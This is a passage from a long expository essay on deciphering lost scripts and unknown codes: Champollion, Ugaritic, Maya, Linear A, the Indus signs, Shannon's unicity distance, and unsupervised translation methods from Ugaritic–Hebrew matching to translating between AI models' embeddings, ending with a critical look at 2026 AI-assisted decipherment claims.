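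Jean-François Champollion had also leaned towards the symbolic view. In 1821 he counted 1,419 hieroglyphs on the stone but fewer than 500 words in the Greek, which meant there were too many signs for each to stand for an idea. He compared the names Ptolemy and Cleopatra, which share the sounds *p*, *o* and *l*, and found the same signs in the expected places. In September 1822 he tried a much older royal name. It began with a picture of the sun and ended with two signs for *s*. In Coptic, which the Egyptian church still used in worship, the word for "sun" is *re*. The sign in the middle also appeared on the Rosetta Stone where the Greek mentioned a birthday, and the Coptic for "give birth" is *mise*. The name was Rameses, so the Egyptians had spelled their own kings' names by sound as well. The Greek text gave Champollion the rough meaning of the signs, but he needed Coptic to connect them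 with Egyptian words.

Ugaritic was much easier to decipher. Excavators found the first tablets in 1929 at Ras Shamra, on the Syrian coast. Charles Virolleaud published them quickly and pointed out that the script had only about thirty signs, so it was probably an alphabet. The words were very short, which was consistent with scribes leaving out most vowels, as in Hebrew and Phoenician. Hans Bauer, a German specialist in Semitic languages, guessed that the language was related to those two. He knew which consonants they use most often as prefixes, suffixes and one-letter words, and looked for signs that appeared in the same positions. Once he had assigned sounds to a few signs, he could search for common words such as *mlk*, "king". The French scholar Édouard Dhorme corrected some of Bauer's mistakes, and by the end of 1930 specialists could read most of the signs. Excavators later found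 a school tablet that lists the letters beside Babylonian syllable signs, which confirmed the sounds.

Bauer had started by choosing a language, as Kober's rivals did with Linear B. His choice was better than theirs because the place where the tablets were found and the shortness of the words were good evidence for it. A wrong choice would also have shown up quickly, since a script with thirty letters and fixed values leaves little room for adjustment.

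The Maya case had the most promising anchors. Several million people still speak Mayan languages, and in about 1566 Diego de Landa, a Spanish priest in Yucatán, wrote down what he took to be the Maya alphabet. He had said the names of the Spanish letters and asked a Maya scribe to write each one. For *b*, which Spaniards call *be*, the scribe wrote the sign for the syllable *be*. Scholars who later tried to read Maya texts with Landa's alphabet got nonsense, and many gave up on the idea that the signs recorded sounds.

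In 1952 the Soviet scholar Yuri Knorozov treated Landa's signs as syllables. In one of the few surviving Maya books, two signs stand above a picture of a turkey, and the first is Landa's *cu*. The word for "turkey" in Yucatec, a living Mayan language, is *kutz*, so Knorozov read the pair as *ku-tzu*, with a silent final vowel. The sign he read as *tzu* also begins a pair above a picture of a dog, and the second sign there is Landa's *l*. A Yucatec word for "dog" is *tzul*, so the value he had taken from the turkey picture also gave the right word for the dog. Eric Thompson, the most influential Maya scholar of the time, rejected the approach, and many Western colleagues followed him in rejecting it into the 1970s.

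Linear A is the older Cretan script from which Linear B developed. The two scripts share about 60 syllable signs, so scholars can pronounce much of Linear A if they assume that the sounds stayed the same when Greek scribes took over the signs. This puts them in roughly the same position as with Etruscan, but with much less to read. The entire corpus is about 7,500 characters, according to Stuff, and many of the texts are inventories with almost no sentences. The word *ku-ro* comes before sums, so it must mean something like "total". Cyrus Gordon, an American scholar who argued in 1957 that the language was Semitic, connected it with the Semitic *kull*, "all". The match is reasonable, but a few like it will turn up by chance in almost any language with a large enough dictionary, and Gordon did not find enough of them to persuade most other scholars.

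### Is it language at all?

The decipherers of Ugaritic and Linear B could safely assume that the signs recorded a language. It is uncertain whether the Indus signs do, and a similar doubt applies to latent tokens, which are sometimes unnecessary for the model's answer. The Indus civilisation flourished between about 2600 and 1900 BC in what is now Pakistan and north-western India. It left between four and five thousand objects, mostly seals, with short rows of signs, and would-be decipherers have published more than a hundred readings of them.

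Some of these readings came from very good scholars. In the late 1960s Knorozov's team and a Finnish team under Asko Parpola both announced that computer analysis of the signs' positions had proved that the language was an early form of Dravidian, the family that includes Tamil. Farmer, Sproat and Witzel (2004) report in *The Collapse of the Indus-Script Thesis* that even Chadwick briefly believed the Finns. They point out that nearly all symbol systems have regularities of position, including airport signs with several icons. They add that anyone free to invent rules along the way can produce a half-convincing reading of any signs in any language.

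Farmer and colleagues think the Indus signs were not writing. The inscriptions average 4.6 signs, fewer than one in a hundred has as many as ten, and the longest on a single surface has 17. Defenders of the script had long supposed that the Indus people wrote longer texts on palm leaves or cloth, which rotted. Farmer and colleagues answer that other literate peoples who used perishable materials also left long texts on durable ones. Only 21 or 22 inscriptions survive in Linear Elamite, a script used by near neighbours of the Indus civilisation, but most of them are longer than the longest Indus text. This is a good argument against the existence of lost long texts, but a weaker one against the idea that the signs recorded speech at all, since a seal with only a name and a title would also be short.

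In 2009 Rao, Yadav and colleagues, in *Entropic Evidence for Linguistic Structure in the Indus Script*, tried to answer with statistics. They measured how freely one sign can follow another. Suppose that P(i) is the frequency of sign *i*, and P(j|i) is the probability that sign *j* comes immediately after it. The conditional entropy is then

C = − Σᵢ P(i) Σⱼ P(j|i) log P(j|i)

If every sign has only one possible successor, C is zero. If all 417 signs in their list are equally likely to follow any given sign, C is log₂ 417, or about 8.7 bits. Languages fall in between. In English, *u* nearly always follows *q*, but many letters can follow *t*.

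Rao's team computed C for 1,548 lines of Indus text and for samples of English, Sumerian, Old Tamil and Sanskrit. For comparison, they also computed it for human DNA, bacterial proteins, a computer program and two artificial systems, one with random order and one with completely fixed order. The value for the Indus signs fell within the range of the languages, between those for English letters and English words. The team concluded that this result, given earlier evidence of order in the inscriptions, made it more likely that the signs represent language.

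Sproat, in *Ancient Symbols, Computational Linguistics, and the Reviewing Practices*, objected that nearly every useful symbol system should fall in the same middle range. If one symbol always determined the next, there would be little point in writing the second. Symbols are also unlikely to be completely random and equally frequent, because the things people use them for are not equally common. Sproat demonstrated the problem with artificial text made from 400 signs. He drew each sign at random, independently of the one before, giving the sign of rank *r* a frequency proportional to 1/r^1.5. The text had no grammar, yet its entropy curve fitted the Indus results very well.

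Rao, Yadav and colleagues (2010), in *Entropy, the Indus Script, and Language*, replied that they had never offered entropy as proof. They compared it to seeing stripes in a dim jungle, which makes a tiger more likely but doesn't rule out a zebra. They said entropy was only one of several script-like properties, along with a consistent direction of writing, the joining of signs, and use on many kinds of object. They argued that a non-linguistic system might have one or two of these but would be very unlikely to have them all.

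The analogy is fair as far as it goes, but stripes are evidence of a tiger only if tigers are more likely than the other animals in the jungle to have them. Testing the argument therefore required measuring real non-linguistic systems. *A Statistical Comparison of Written Language and Nonlinguistic Symbol Systems* (Sproat, 2014) compared seven of them, including totem poles, weather icons and the symbols of gods on Mesopotamian boundary stones, with fourteen writing systems. The two groups were thoroughly mixed in conditional entropy. The boundary stones, which Rao's team had taken as an example of rigid order, had the highest of all, and Chinese had the lowest. Two other measures separated the groups fairly well and put the Indus signs with the non-linguistic systems. But Sproat found that both mostly reflected the average length of the texts, so they add little to the argument from the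 brevity of the Indus texts.

The claim that no emblem system would have the whole set of properties lasted longer. Raghavendra (2026) tested it in *On the Non-Specificity of Statistical Measures Used in Script Decipherment* by building an emblem system called SIGIL, which produces inscriptions for the seals and jars of an imaginary administration. An inscription might name a god, a guild, a rank and an allowance of goods, but no sign has a sound or stands for a word. The main corpus has 3,000 texts, averaging 4.6 signs each. Its conditional entropy lies between those of English letters and English words, and its frequency curve has an exponent of 2.57, compared with 2.59 for the Indus signs. The corpus also has a usual direction of writing, joined signs, and different sets of common first and last signs.

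Raghavendra designed SIGIL with the published statistics in view, so it shows that such a system is possible but not how common such systems were. Nair (2026), in *How Non-Linguistic Is the Indus Sign System?*, found that two other simulated systems, one modelled on heraldry and one on administrative codes, each failed to match the Indus signs on some measures. About 33% of the Indus signs occur only once, compared with 10% in the simulated heraldry and 44% in the simulated codes. This rules out those two models, but Nair does not take it as proof that the signs encode language. After more than twenty years of argument, both sides' statistics are compatible with either answer. Sproat agrees with Rao and colleagues that a convincing decipherment would show that the signs are writing.

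### How much text is enough?

A record may be language and still be too short to have only one solution. In 1949 Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, worked out how much text a codebreaker needs. He called this length the unicity distance:

U = H(K) / D

*U* is the number of letters of coded text at which only one sensible solution is likely to remain. *K* is the key, the table that shows which letter each sign stands for. *H(K)* is the entropy of the key, the number of bits needed to specify it. If all keys are equally likely, this is the base-2 logarithm of the number of keys. *D* is the redundancy of the language, the number of bits each letter could carry if every string of letters were acceptable, minus the number it carries in real text.

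The formula comes from counting the wrong keys that produce plausible text. A wrong key turns the coded text into a roughly random string of letters, and about one in 2^(nD) random strings of *n* letters looks like real language. There are 2^H(K) keys to try, so about 2^(H(K) − nD) wrong keys will produce plausible text. This number falls to one when *n* equals H(K)/D.

In a simple substitution cipher, each letter of the English alphabet stands for another. There are 26! possible keys, and log₂ 26! is about 88 bits. A letter could carry log₂ 26, or 4.7 bits, but in ordinary English it carries only about 1.5, so *D* is about 3.2. The unicity distance is therefore 88/3.2, or about 28 letters. With 20 letters, about 2²⁴ (17 million) keys would still give plausible English, although many of these differ only in letters that the message does not use. With 40 letters, the expected number of wrong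 keys that would do so is about one in a trillion. Shannon noted that the estimate of 28 letters fits the experience of codebreakers, who nearly always find a single solution with 30 letters and can often find several with 20.

The same calculation for a syllabary of 87 signs, about the size of Linear B, gives 87! keys, or about 440 bits. The redundancy of the text depends on the language and the spelling. About 220 signs are enough if the redundancy is 2 bits per sign, and about 440 if it is 1 bit. Linear A has some 7,500 signs of text, so by this measure scholars have long had plenty.

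Scholars still cannot read Linear A because its language is unknown, whereas Shannon's formula assumes that the codebreaker knows the language and can recognise a correct solution. Without that knowledge, nobody can tell which strings of syllables look right, so redundancy cannot help them choose between keys. Elizabeth Barber, whose *Archaeological Decipherment* (1974) covers how much text different scripts require, gives a less hopeful estimate for Linear A in Language Log's *Decipherment of Linear A*. She says there is still too little text for a provable decipherment if the language is unrelated to any known one, or if it works like a Semitic language.

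In Semitic languages, the consonants of a word carry its basic meaning and the vowels carry much of the grammar, but a syllabic sign merges the two. The Arabic for "he wrote" is *kataba* and for "it was written" is *kutiba*. In a script like Linear A these would be *ka-ta-ba* and *ku-ti-ba*, which share only the last sign. Someone using Kober's method of looking for a fixed stem with changing endings would therefore find very little.

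Shannon's formula also assumes a fixed relation between signs and letters. The spelling rules of Linear B fit this assumption only loosely, and some readings of the Indus signs don't fit it at all. In 2024 a writer using the name Yajnadevam published a Sanskrit reading of the signs. According to ThePrint, it treats the whole corpus as a cryptogram of the kind Shannon studied. Raghavendra reconstructed the method as closely as its incomplete description allowed and applied it to SIGIL. The program gave each sign a letter, let several signs share a letter, and counted an inscription as readable if the result could be divided completely into dictionary words. By this test, 83% of the inscriptions were readable in English, 88% in Sanskrit and 68% in Tamil.

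The formula would seem to rule this out if readings had the redundancy of real English, with its grammar and sense, which is 3.2 bits per letter. If each of SIGIL's 419 signs can stand for any of 26 letters, the key has about 1,970 bits, and at that redundancy a text of about 615 signs should eliminate every wrong key. The SIGIL corpus has 13,717 signs. But the program accepted any string of dictionary words and could leave one inscription in six unread. The effective redundancy is therefore much lower, and nobody can claim that a reading is unique without calculating it.

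### Four translators and one inscription

In the 1850s many people doubted that anyone could read Assyrian cuneiform. A single sign could stand for several syllables or for a whole word, so translators seemed free to pick whichever value suited them. In 1857 William Henry Fox Talbot translated a long inscription of King Tiglath-Pileser I from a new copy. He sent his translation under seal to the Royal Asiatic Society in London and proposed that other scholars translate the same text independently. Henry Rawlinson, Edward Hincks and Julius Oppert agreed.

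A committee opened the sealed translations in May and compared them passage by passage. All four gave the same general sense, often in nearly the same words, and Rawlinson's and Hincks's were the closest to each other. The translators disagreed more where the text used rare words. The agreement was good evidence that the signs and the rules for reading them determined most of the translation, because four men choosing sign values to suit themselves would have produced different stories.

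Agreement between translators cannot show that their rules are right, because people who learn the same wrong rules will make the same mistakes. The four translators had all read one another's published work. But their rules could also be checked against a cliff inscription at Behistun in Iran, which gives the same text in Old Persian, Elamite and Babylonian, a language very close to Assyrian.

Raghavendra applied a similar test to the Sanskrit readings produced by SIGIL. The program generated six keys, each from a different random resampling of the inscriptions. Any one key might have looked impressive alone, since each made more than 93.5% of the corpus readable, but the six agreed on only 9.3% of the sign values.

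### New text, free choices and controls

A correct reading should also work on text that played no part in producing it. The tripod tablet provided this test for Linear B. For hieroglyphs, the best test came in 1866, when the German Egyptologist Karl Richard Lepsius found another decree in Egyptian and Greek at Tanis. Champollion's system worked on the new text, and he could not have fitted it to that text because he had died 34 years earlier.

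But success on new text means less when the rules are loose. Raghavendra held back some of the SIGIL inscriptions while the program searched for keys. The share of readable texts fell to 74% for English, 61% for Sanskrit and 44% for Tamil on these inscriptions, still far above the 6% to 9% for random keys. When the program could also add vowels and apply Sanskrit rules for changing the forms of words, it made 93% of the unseen inscriptions readable. All of these readings are false, so a proposed language should be compared with other languages given the same freedom.

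That freedom is easy to underestimate because decipherers tend to add rules one at a time, each to solve a particular problem. Farmer and colleagues observe that the number of rules becomes absurd only when someone applies the system to many texts, and that many decipherers publish only samples. One remedy is to fix the sign values and spelling rules in advance and count every later exception against the reading. Raghavendra also asks that a reading predict outside facts, as when Knorozov's *tzu* led to a word that matched the picture of a dog.

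Another check is to run the method on material where it ought to fail. If a decipherer shuffles the signs and still finds sensible words, the words come from the method. But this control is easy to pass, because shuffling destroys the order of the signs, and systems of emblems have order too. A method that does better on real seals than on shuffled ones may have found only a custom, such as putting a god's emblem before a guild's. The method also needs to fail on ordered signs that don't record language, and on the real signs when the decipherer tries to read them in a language that nobody thinks they record.

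### AI-assisted claims in 2026

An Indus reading announced on November 24, 2026 shows the difference between these controls. Siva Raj, an independent data scientist, said that he and a collaborator had used the AI assistant Claude to read nearly two-thirds of the inscriptions. National Geographic's *Can AI Crack the Code to the Indus Script?* (2026) describes the method. The pair assumed that most signs stood for whole words and that many of the seals carried names and titles. Claude judged what each sign depicted, such as a fish, and translated it into Old Tamil, Sanskrit and Munda, a family of Indian languages. It then compared how well proper names in each language fitted the seals, and Tamil names fitted best. As a control, the pair repeated the tests on seals with scrambled signs.

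Harsha Garlapati, an information architect, then ran Japanese through the same code and found that a seal could be "read" in Japanese too. Garlapati suspects that the result depends on choosing names that are easy to match to pictures. This one seal shows that the scrambled control did not test the most important weakness, though it is not a full comparison. Raj's reading would need to outperform readings in Japanese and other unrelated languages by a wide margin, with equally large lists of names for each language.

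The most ambitious recent claim about Linear A came from Tom Di Mino, a self-taught AI engineer who used Claude Code, a programming assistant, to search the digitised inscriptions and test hypotheses. *AI Engineer Claims to Have Cracked Linear A* (AI Clambake, 2026), whose writer knows Di Mino socially, reports that he identifies the language as an extinct Semitic one, as Gordon did. His main evidence is a formula that recurs in prayers at five sanctuaries. In one version, the first word is *a-ta-i-?-wa-ja*, where the question mark stands for sign 301, which does not occur in Linear B. Di Mino reads this sign as *na*, which gives him the consonants *n-w-y*, a Semitic root meaning "to dwell".

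The same inscription has an ordinary sign for *na*, in *u-na-ka-na-si* and *i-pi-na-ma*. Di Mino therefore has to assume that the script had two signs for similar sounds, which is possible, but he needs this extra assumption for the word on which his reading depends. He also proposes values for 12 other unknown signs and translations of 408 terms, which is a lot to get from about 7,500 characters. His Semitic solution belongs to one of the two classes that Barber thinks there is too little text to prove. Linguists at Rutgers and Cambridge were reviewing the work in June. At the end of July, Ars Technica still said Linear A had no confirmed link to any known language, and the decipherment has not won general acceptance.

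Woods and Jemelka, who use Claude Code, ChatGPT and Codex as research assistants, claim much less. They leave the language of Linear A unresolved and focus on the structure of the accounts, such as totals, deficits and quantities. Anyone can test a proposed word for "deficit" by checking whether the numbers beside it make up the difference.

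## Can a computer decipher a language without parallel text?

Programs have matched Ugaritic words with Hebrew ones, and Linear B words with Greek ones, without a parallel text. Scholars had already deciphered both scripts, so the researchers could check the answers. The researchers also told the programs which known language to use, which Michael Ventris had to work out himself when he deciphered Linear B. Later programs have translated between the vectors of different AI models, which have no spelling to compare.

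Most of these programs guess a mapping from the unknown language to the known one, score the output by how well it fits the known language, adjust the mapping to raise the score, and repeat. *A Statistical Model for Lost Language Decipherment* (Snyder, Barzilay and Knight, 2010) illustrates the reasoning with an imaginary lost language that is really English written in numerals. Three of its words are 15234, 1525 and 4352. The endings 34 and 5 both follow 152, so a solver who suspects a relative of English might try *-ed* and *-s*. Then 3 is *e*, 4 is *d* and 5 is *s*, and 4352 becomes *des?*, which is probably *desk*. If so, 2 is *k*, 152 is *?sk*, and the other two words are *asked* and *asks*. The solver needs to know English endings and English words to work this out.

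### Ugaritic, with Hebrew supplied

Snyder's team gave their program 7,386 different Ugaritic words and the vocabulary of the Hebrew Bible, in which specialists had already marked the prefixes, stems and suffixes. The program goes through the Ugaritic words one at a time, drawing a new guess about how each word divides and which Hebrew word it corresponds to. It favours guesses that fit its current guesses about all the other words, so a pairing of letters or endings that explains many words tends to be used for more of them. The program also gives more weight to mappings in which each letter has only one or two counterparts.

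An older method, which treated Ugaritic as Hebrew written in a substitution cipher, found the right counterparts for 22 of the 30 letters and translated 29% of the words that have Hebrew cognates. The new program started from that method's output, matched 29 letters correctly and translated 60.4% of those words. Without the preference for few counterparts per letter, it translated 46.1%.

These percentages leave out most of the vocabulary. The researchers could identify Hebrew cognates for only 2,155 of the Ugaritic words. The program correctly translated about 1,300 of these, or 18% of the total vocabulary. The words without identified Hebrew cognates include personal names and words whose relatives survive only in other Semitic languages. A specialist could also use those languages, and the context of each word, which the program ignored.

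### Four assumptions about related languages

Luo, Cao and Barzilay (2019), in *Neural Decipherment via Minimum-Cost Flow*, wanted a method that would work for more than one script. They did without the marked prefixes and suffixes and relied on four general assumptions about a lost language and its known relative:

1. Matching characters occur in similar places in matching words.
2. Matching words keep their characters in the same order.
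3. A word usually has only one partner in the other language.
4. A substantial part of the lost vocabulary has partners in the known language.

The first two assumptions shape the design of a neural network that reads a word in the lost language sign by sign and guesses the related word in the known language letter by letter. The network builds its vectors for the characters of both languages from one shared set of basic vectors, so a sign and a letter that behave alike can end up with similar vectors. It also uses the current sign directly when choosing the next letter, because that choice should depend mainly on the matching sign and much less on the rest of the word.

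To keep the characters in order, the researchers added a penalty to the training:

Ω = Σₜ (pₜ − pₜ₋₁ − 1)²

Here *pₜ* is the position in the lost word that the network draws on when it writes letter *t*. If the positions run 1, 2, 3, 4, the penalty is zero. If they run 1, 2, 4, 3, the penalty is 0 + 1 + 4 = 5. For Linear B the researchers changed the formula to compare each position with the one two letters earlier, because a syllable sign usually corresponds to two Greek letters.

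The other two assumptions govern how the program pairs up whole words. It treats the pairing as a minimum-cost flow problem, a standard optimisation problem about shipping goods through a network as cheaply as possible. Each lost word can send out one unit and each known word can take in one. In place of a shipping cost, each pairing has an expected edit distance, which is the average number of letter insertions, deletions and changes needed to turn the neural network's guesses into the known word. The researchers set how many units must get through, and a solver finds the set of pairs with the lowest total distance.

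Suppose the network's guess for *a-mi-ni-so* is 2 edits away from *Amnisos* and 5 from *Knossos*, while its guess for *ko-no-so* is 3 edits from *Amnisos* and 4 from *Knossos*. Matching each word to its nearest name would assign both to *Amnisos*. But the solver allows only one word per name, so it picks the pairing with the smaller total distance. The correct pairing totals 2 + 4 = 6 edits and the reverse totals 5 + 3 = 8, so the solver matches both words correctly.

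Training alternates between the two parts. At the start, every possible pair has the same small weight. The program trains the network on the weighted pairs, uses it to calculate the costs, solves the flow problem, and trains a fresh network on the new pairs. Using a fresh network keeps errors learned from a bad set of pairs from carrying over. The program also blends each new set with the previous one, because the solver gives most pairs a weight of zero and could throw out many true ones too early.

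| Test | Luo and colleagues | Best earlier result |
|---|---|---|
| Ugaritic and Hebrew, cognates only | 93.5% | 90.4% |
| Ugaritic and Hebrew, with unpaired words | 65.9% | 60.4% |
| Linear B and Greek, matched word lists | 84.7% | none |
| Linear B and Greek names only | 67.3% | none |

The Linear B tests were easier than the task Ventris faced, and not only because the program was given Greek. The researchers took 919 word pairs from a modern lexicon of Linear B and left out uncertain translations. In the names test, they kept all 919 Linear B words but only 455 Greek words, the names of places, gods or people, to imitate the way Ventris used the towns of Crete. About half of the Linear B words then had no Greek counterpart, but every Greek name still had a Linear B one, whereas Ventris could not be sure that the town of Amnisos was on the tablets at all.

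Some of the settings also seem to have depended on the known answers. For Ugaritic, the researchers let each Hebrew word match up to three Ugaritic words because this gave better results, a comparison nobody could make for an undeciphered script.

### What happened when they removed the assumptions

Luo and colleagues repeated the harder Ugaritic test with parts of the program removed. Removing either the penalty for breaking the order of the characters or the direct link between matching characters reduced accuracy from 65.9% to 0%. Removing both the flow step and the repeated rounds of training reduced it to 8.6%.

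Without this assumption, the program stopped working, probably because it learns from its own output. Bad pairs train a bad network, which produces more bad pairs, and there are no correct translations to break the cycle. Snyder's program lost only 14 percentage points of accuracy without its preference for few counterparts, but it began with most of the letters right.

The assumption about order is safe for cognates because they descend from the same older word, and sound changes rarely change the order of its sounds. Latent tokens and English words have no common ancestor, so this justification doesn't apply to them.

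### Matching words by meaning

Latent tokens have no spelling, so methods that ignore spelling may be more useful for reading them. *Word Translation Without Parallel Data* (Conneau, Lample and colleagues, 2017) represents each word as a vector, a list of 300 numbers that a program learns from the contexts in which the word appears. Words that appear in similar contexts, such as *cat* and *dog*, get similar vectors. The individual numbers are arbitrary, but the pattern of which words are close together is often much the same in two languages. In 2013, Tomas Mikolov and colleagues used 5,000 known translation pairs to find a linear map from one language's vectors to another's, and Conneau's team tried to find such a map without any pairs.

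They looked for a rotation, *W*, that would align the cloud of English vectors with the cloud of Italian ones. A second network, called the discriminator, learned to distinguish rotated English vectors from Italian vectors, while the program adjusted *W* to make the discriminator fail. If the two clouds have the same irregular shape, they should be hard to tell apart only when words with the same meaning, such as *cat* and *gatto*, lie close together.

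This gives a rough fit. The program then picks out frequent words that are each other's nearest neighbours, treats them as a small dictionary, and calculates the rotation that fits this dictionary best. If the columns of *X* and *Y* hold the vectors of the paired words, it needs the *W* that makes *WX* as close as possible to *Y*. The solution is

W = UVᵀ, where UΣVᵀ = YXᵀ

The right-hand equation is the singular value decomposition, a standard way of factoring a matrix. The better rotation yields a better dictionary, so the program can repeat the step. When it looks up translations, it also lowers the scores of "hubs", words that are close to almost everything.

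For English to Spanish, the method picked the right word out of 200,000 for 81.7% of the test words. With a real 5,000-word dictionary, the same calculation was right for 81.4%. The scores without and with the dictionary were 44.0% and 51.7% for Russian, and 32.5% and 42.7% for Chinese.

The researchers had far more text than exists for any lost script, and it covered the same subjects in every language because it came from Wikipedia. In an English–Italian test, accuracy rose from 45.1% to 66.2% when they switched to vectors trained on Wikipedia, and they attributed most of the gain to the change of text.

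In *On the Limitations of Unsupervised Bilingual Dictionary Induction*, Søgaard, Ruder and Vulić (2018) tested the method under less favourable conditions. From English, it scored 82% for Spanish and 45% for Hungarian, but less than 0.1% for Finnish, Estonian and Greek. About one run in ten with these three languages did much better, reaching roughly 33%, the method's score for Turkish. Using more text did not help Finnish, which still scored 0% with a collection of 1.7 billion words. The score for Spanish fell almost to zero when the English and Spanish texts came from different fields, such as medicine and parliamentary debates, and to zero when the researchers trained the two sets of vectors with different algorithms.

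Søgaard and colleagues raised accuracy on the difficult languages with a very weak clue. They started from words spelled the same in both vocabularies, without checking that they meant the same thing, and accuracy rose to 28% for Finnish, 31% for Estonian and 43% for Greek. *A Simple and Effective Approach to Robust Unsupervised Bilingual Dictionary Induction* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2020) offers an explanation that also fits the decipherment program. The refinement loop works only if its starting point is good enough. For distant pairs such as English and Japanese, the first rough fit isn't good enough, and accuracy is 0%.

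### Translating between AI models

In *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025) translated between AI models with different designs, using a program called vec2vec. This had seemed unlikely, since vectors from two training algorithms could not be aligned even for English and Spanish. Vec2vec works on text embeddings, single vectors that each stand for a whole passage and that search engines use to find related documents. The researchers imagined an attacker who steals a database of embeddings but has neither the documents nor the model that produced the vectors. The attacker can run a different model on other texts, and knows only something general about the stolen documents, such as that they are in English.

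The program converts the embeddings of both models into a shared format and then into either model's format. As in Conneau's method, discriminators push the converted vectors to look like genuine ones. An embedding must also come out nearly unchanged whether it is converted to the shared format and back or to the other model's format and back. Embeddings that were close together before conversion must stay close together.

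The researchers tested 20 combinations of source and target model. For each translated embedding, they checked whether the nearest of 8,192 candidates was the target model's embedding of the same passage. It was in 82% to 100% of cases. Translation contributed little to some of these scores, because three of the five models had the same underlying network and their embeddings nearly always matched without it. Between models with different underlying networks, untranslated embeddings matched 0% of the time, so the matches there were due to vec2vec's translation.

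Vec2vec did worse on unfamiliar material. The researchers had trained it on passages from Wikipedia, and when it translated embeddings of medical records between models with different underlying networks, its accuracy ranged from 1% to 60%. Translations into the format of CLIP, a model trained partly on images, were right between 0% and 35% of the time. Like the decipherment program, vec2vec failed abruptly. In one test, removing either the round-trip requirement or the requirement to preserve closeness reduced accuracy from 91% to 0%. Accuracy was 81% with a million embeddings from one model and 50,000 from the other, but 1% when the second model supplied only 10,000.

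Dar (2025), in *mini-vec2vec*, replaced most of this machinery with a single, nearly rigid rotation. The resulting method needs much less computation, is more stable and, by Dar's account, is at least as accurate. The program sorts each model's embeddings into clusters, which might correspond to topics such as sport or medicine. For each model, it makes a table of how similar every cluster is to every other, then looks for the pairing of clusters that makes the two tables match best. It fits a rotation to these rough pairs and refines it repeatedly. As with Kober's triplets, items are matched by their relations to one another, before anyone knows what any item means. But Dar assumes that both sets of texts come from the same distribution, since otherwise the clusters might not correspond.

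### Do different models share one geometry?

These methods depend on the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024. They argued that as neural networks grow, their internal vectors converge on a common representation of the world, whatever kind of data they learned from. For models with the same training objective and the same kind of data, Jha and colleagues propose a stronger version, in which the vectors are so alike that a program can learn to translate between them without any paired examples.

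Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, showed that some of the evidence for convergence came from how researchers measured it. Common similarity measures give even unrelated sets of vectors a positive score, which grows with the number of dimensions. Researchers also tend to compare every layer of one model with every layer of another and report the best match, which favours models with many layers. Gröger's team shuffled one set of vectors so that the items no longer corresponded, and counted only similarity above the level found in the shuffled data. Most of the apparent convergence in overall shape disappeared. The models still agreed on which items were neighbours, but not on the distances between them. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) also concludes that relations converge more than distances do. This is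 a problem for methods based on rotation, because a rotation leaves all distances unchanged.

Even agreement about neighbours can be superficial. In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) compared an image model with a language model by counting how many of each item's ten nearest neighbours were the same in both. The overlap was 13.5% among 1,024 captioned images, but 0.8% among 15 million. In a small collection, the nearest neighbour of a car may be any other car. In a large one, the image model's nearest neighbour is a car in the same pose, while the language model's is a caption about the same make of car.

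These objections are weaker against vec2vec than against the general hypothesis, because Koepke and colleagues found that agreement between two models of the same kind held up in larger collections, and vec2vec worked well between text models but badly with CLIP. *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs* (2026) proves that, for one type of training, the solutions must be the same up to a rotation if the data show the same world and the training pairs relate the same states of it. Whether this applies to two real models depends on how closely they meet those conditions.

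Even a perfect correspondence can be hard to find. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) reports a test in which a single speech model processed recordings of two people reading the same sentences. Matching the resulting vectors directly, without rotation, paired every sentence correctly. But a program that had to find the alignment without any known pairs ranked, on average, about 27% of the candidates ahead of the right one.

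### A theory prompted by whales

Whales are unlikely to discuss the same subjects as Wikipedia. Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2022), in *A Theory of Unsupervised Translation Motivated by Understanding Animal Communication*, asked whether translation might still be possible when the two bodies of text differ in subject and structure. Their answer uses a language model as a judge of plausibility. Out of a fixed set of possible translators *f*, it chooses the one whose translations of the messages *x₁ … xₘ* are jointly most probable:

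choose f to minimise Σᵢ log [1 / ρ(f(xᵢ))]

Here *ρ(y)* is the probability the language model gives to the English text *y*, perhaps after a prompt explaining that the speaker is a whale. Suppose a translator renders the word for "reef" as "ocean basin". A message about returning from the ocean basin is as plausible as one about returning from the reef. But if the whale then mentions seeing sea turtles there, the translation becomes less probable, because turtles do not live at the bottom of the deep ocean. Over many messages, such mistakes should add up and make the wrong translators' output less probable than the correct translator's.

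The researchers prove this for two highly simplified kinds of language. In one, every sentence states a relation between two things, such as which animal eats which. Their example has three Welsh sentences, *bwytaodd siarc siarc*, *bwytaodd eog bennog* and *bwytaodd siarc eog*. The English sentences state that sharks eat salmon, salmon eat herring, sharks eat sharks and herring eat small crustaceans. Only sharks eat their own kind, so *siarc* is "shark". *Eog* is then "salmon", *bennog* is "herring" and *bwytaodd* is the word for eating. With high probability, the share of wrong translations is at most of the order of

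log n / (α²d) + (1/α) √(r log n / m)

The unknown language has *r* words for things, the known language has *n*, and *m* is the number of sentences available. The average number of relations per word is *d*, and *α* measures how far the facts expressed in the two languages agree, from 0 to 1. The first term shrinks when each word takes part in more relations, because fewer wrong mappings then fit by accident, so a richer language is easier to translate. The first term quadruples if the agreement is halved. More text cannot make up for this, because it shrinks only the second term.

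The other kind of language has no structure, except that some statements are nonsense in both languages. The error is at most of the order of log|Θ| / (α · min(m, |T|)), where |Θ| is the number of possible translators, |T| is the number of different texts in the unknown language and α is now the share of texts ruled out as nonsense. The amount of text needed grows with the logarithm of the number of possible translators, just as Shannon's unicity distance grows with the logarithm of the number of keys.

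Both results assume that the correct translator is among the candidates and that the language model does not rule out true translations. They do not account for how long a computer would take to find the best candidate, and the experiments used only small artificial languages. Goldwasser and colleagues add that millions of fluent and consistent translations would be a good sign of success, but that a wrong translator could in principle produce them too, and two beings talking through it might both find the conversation natural.

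### Language models as decipherers

Today's language models encode far more information about languages than the programs of 2010 and 2019, and can both generate guesses and assess their plausibility. *Reasoning Over the Glyphs* (2025) tests them on rare scripts, using puzzles from sources such as the UK Linguistics Olympiad, a competition for school students. *AncientBench* (2025) has ten tasks on ancient Chinese characters, centred on excavated documents.

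Both test useful skills, but scholars already know the answers. An Olympiad puzzle also contains enough clues for a student to solve it, often including some translated examples, while an undeciphered script may not. In 2026, people attempted the real task with Claude's help and produced readings of the Indus signs and Linear A, but neither is confirmed.

### Which assumptions carry the load?

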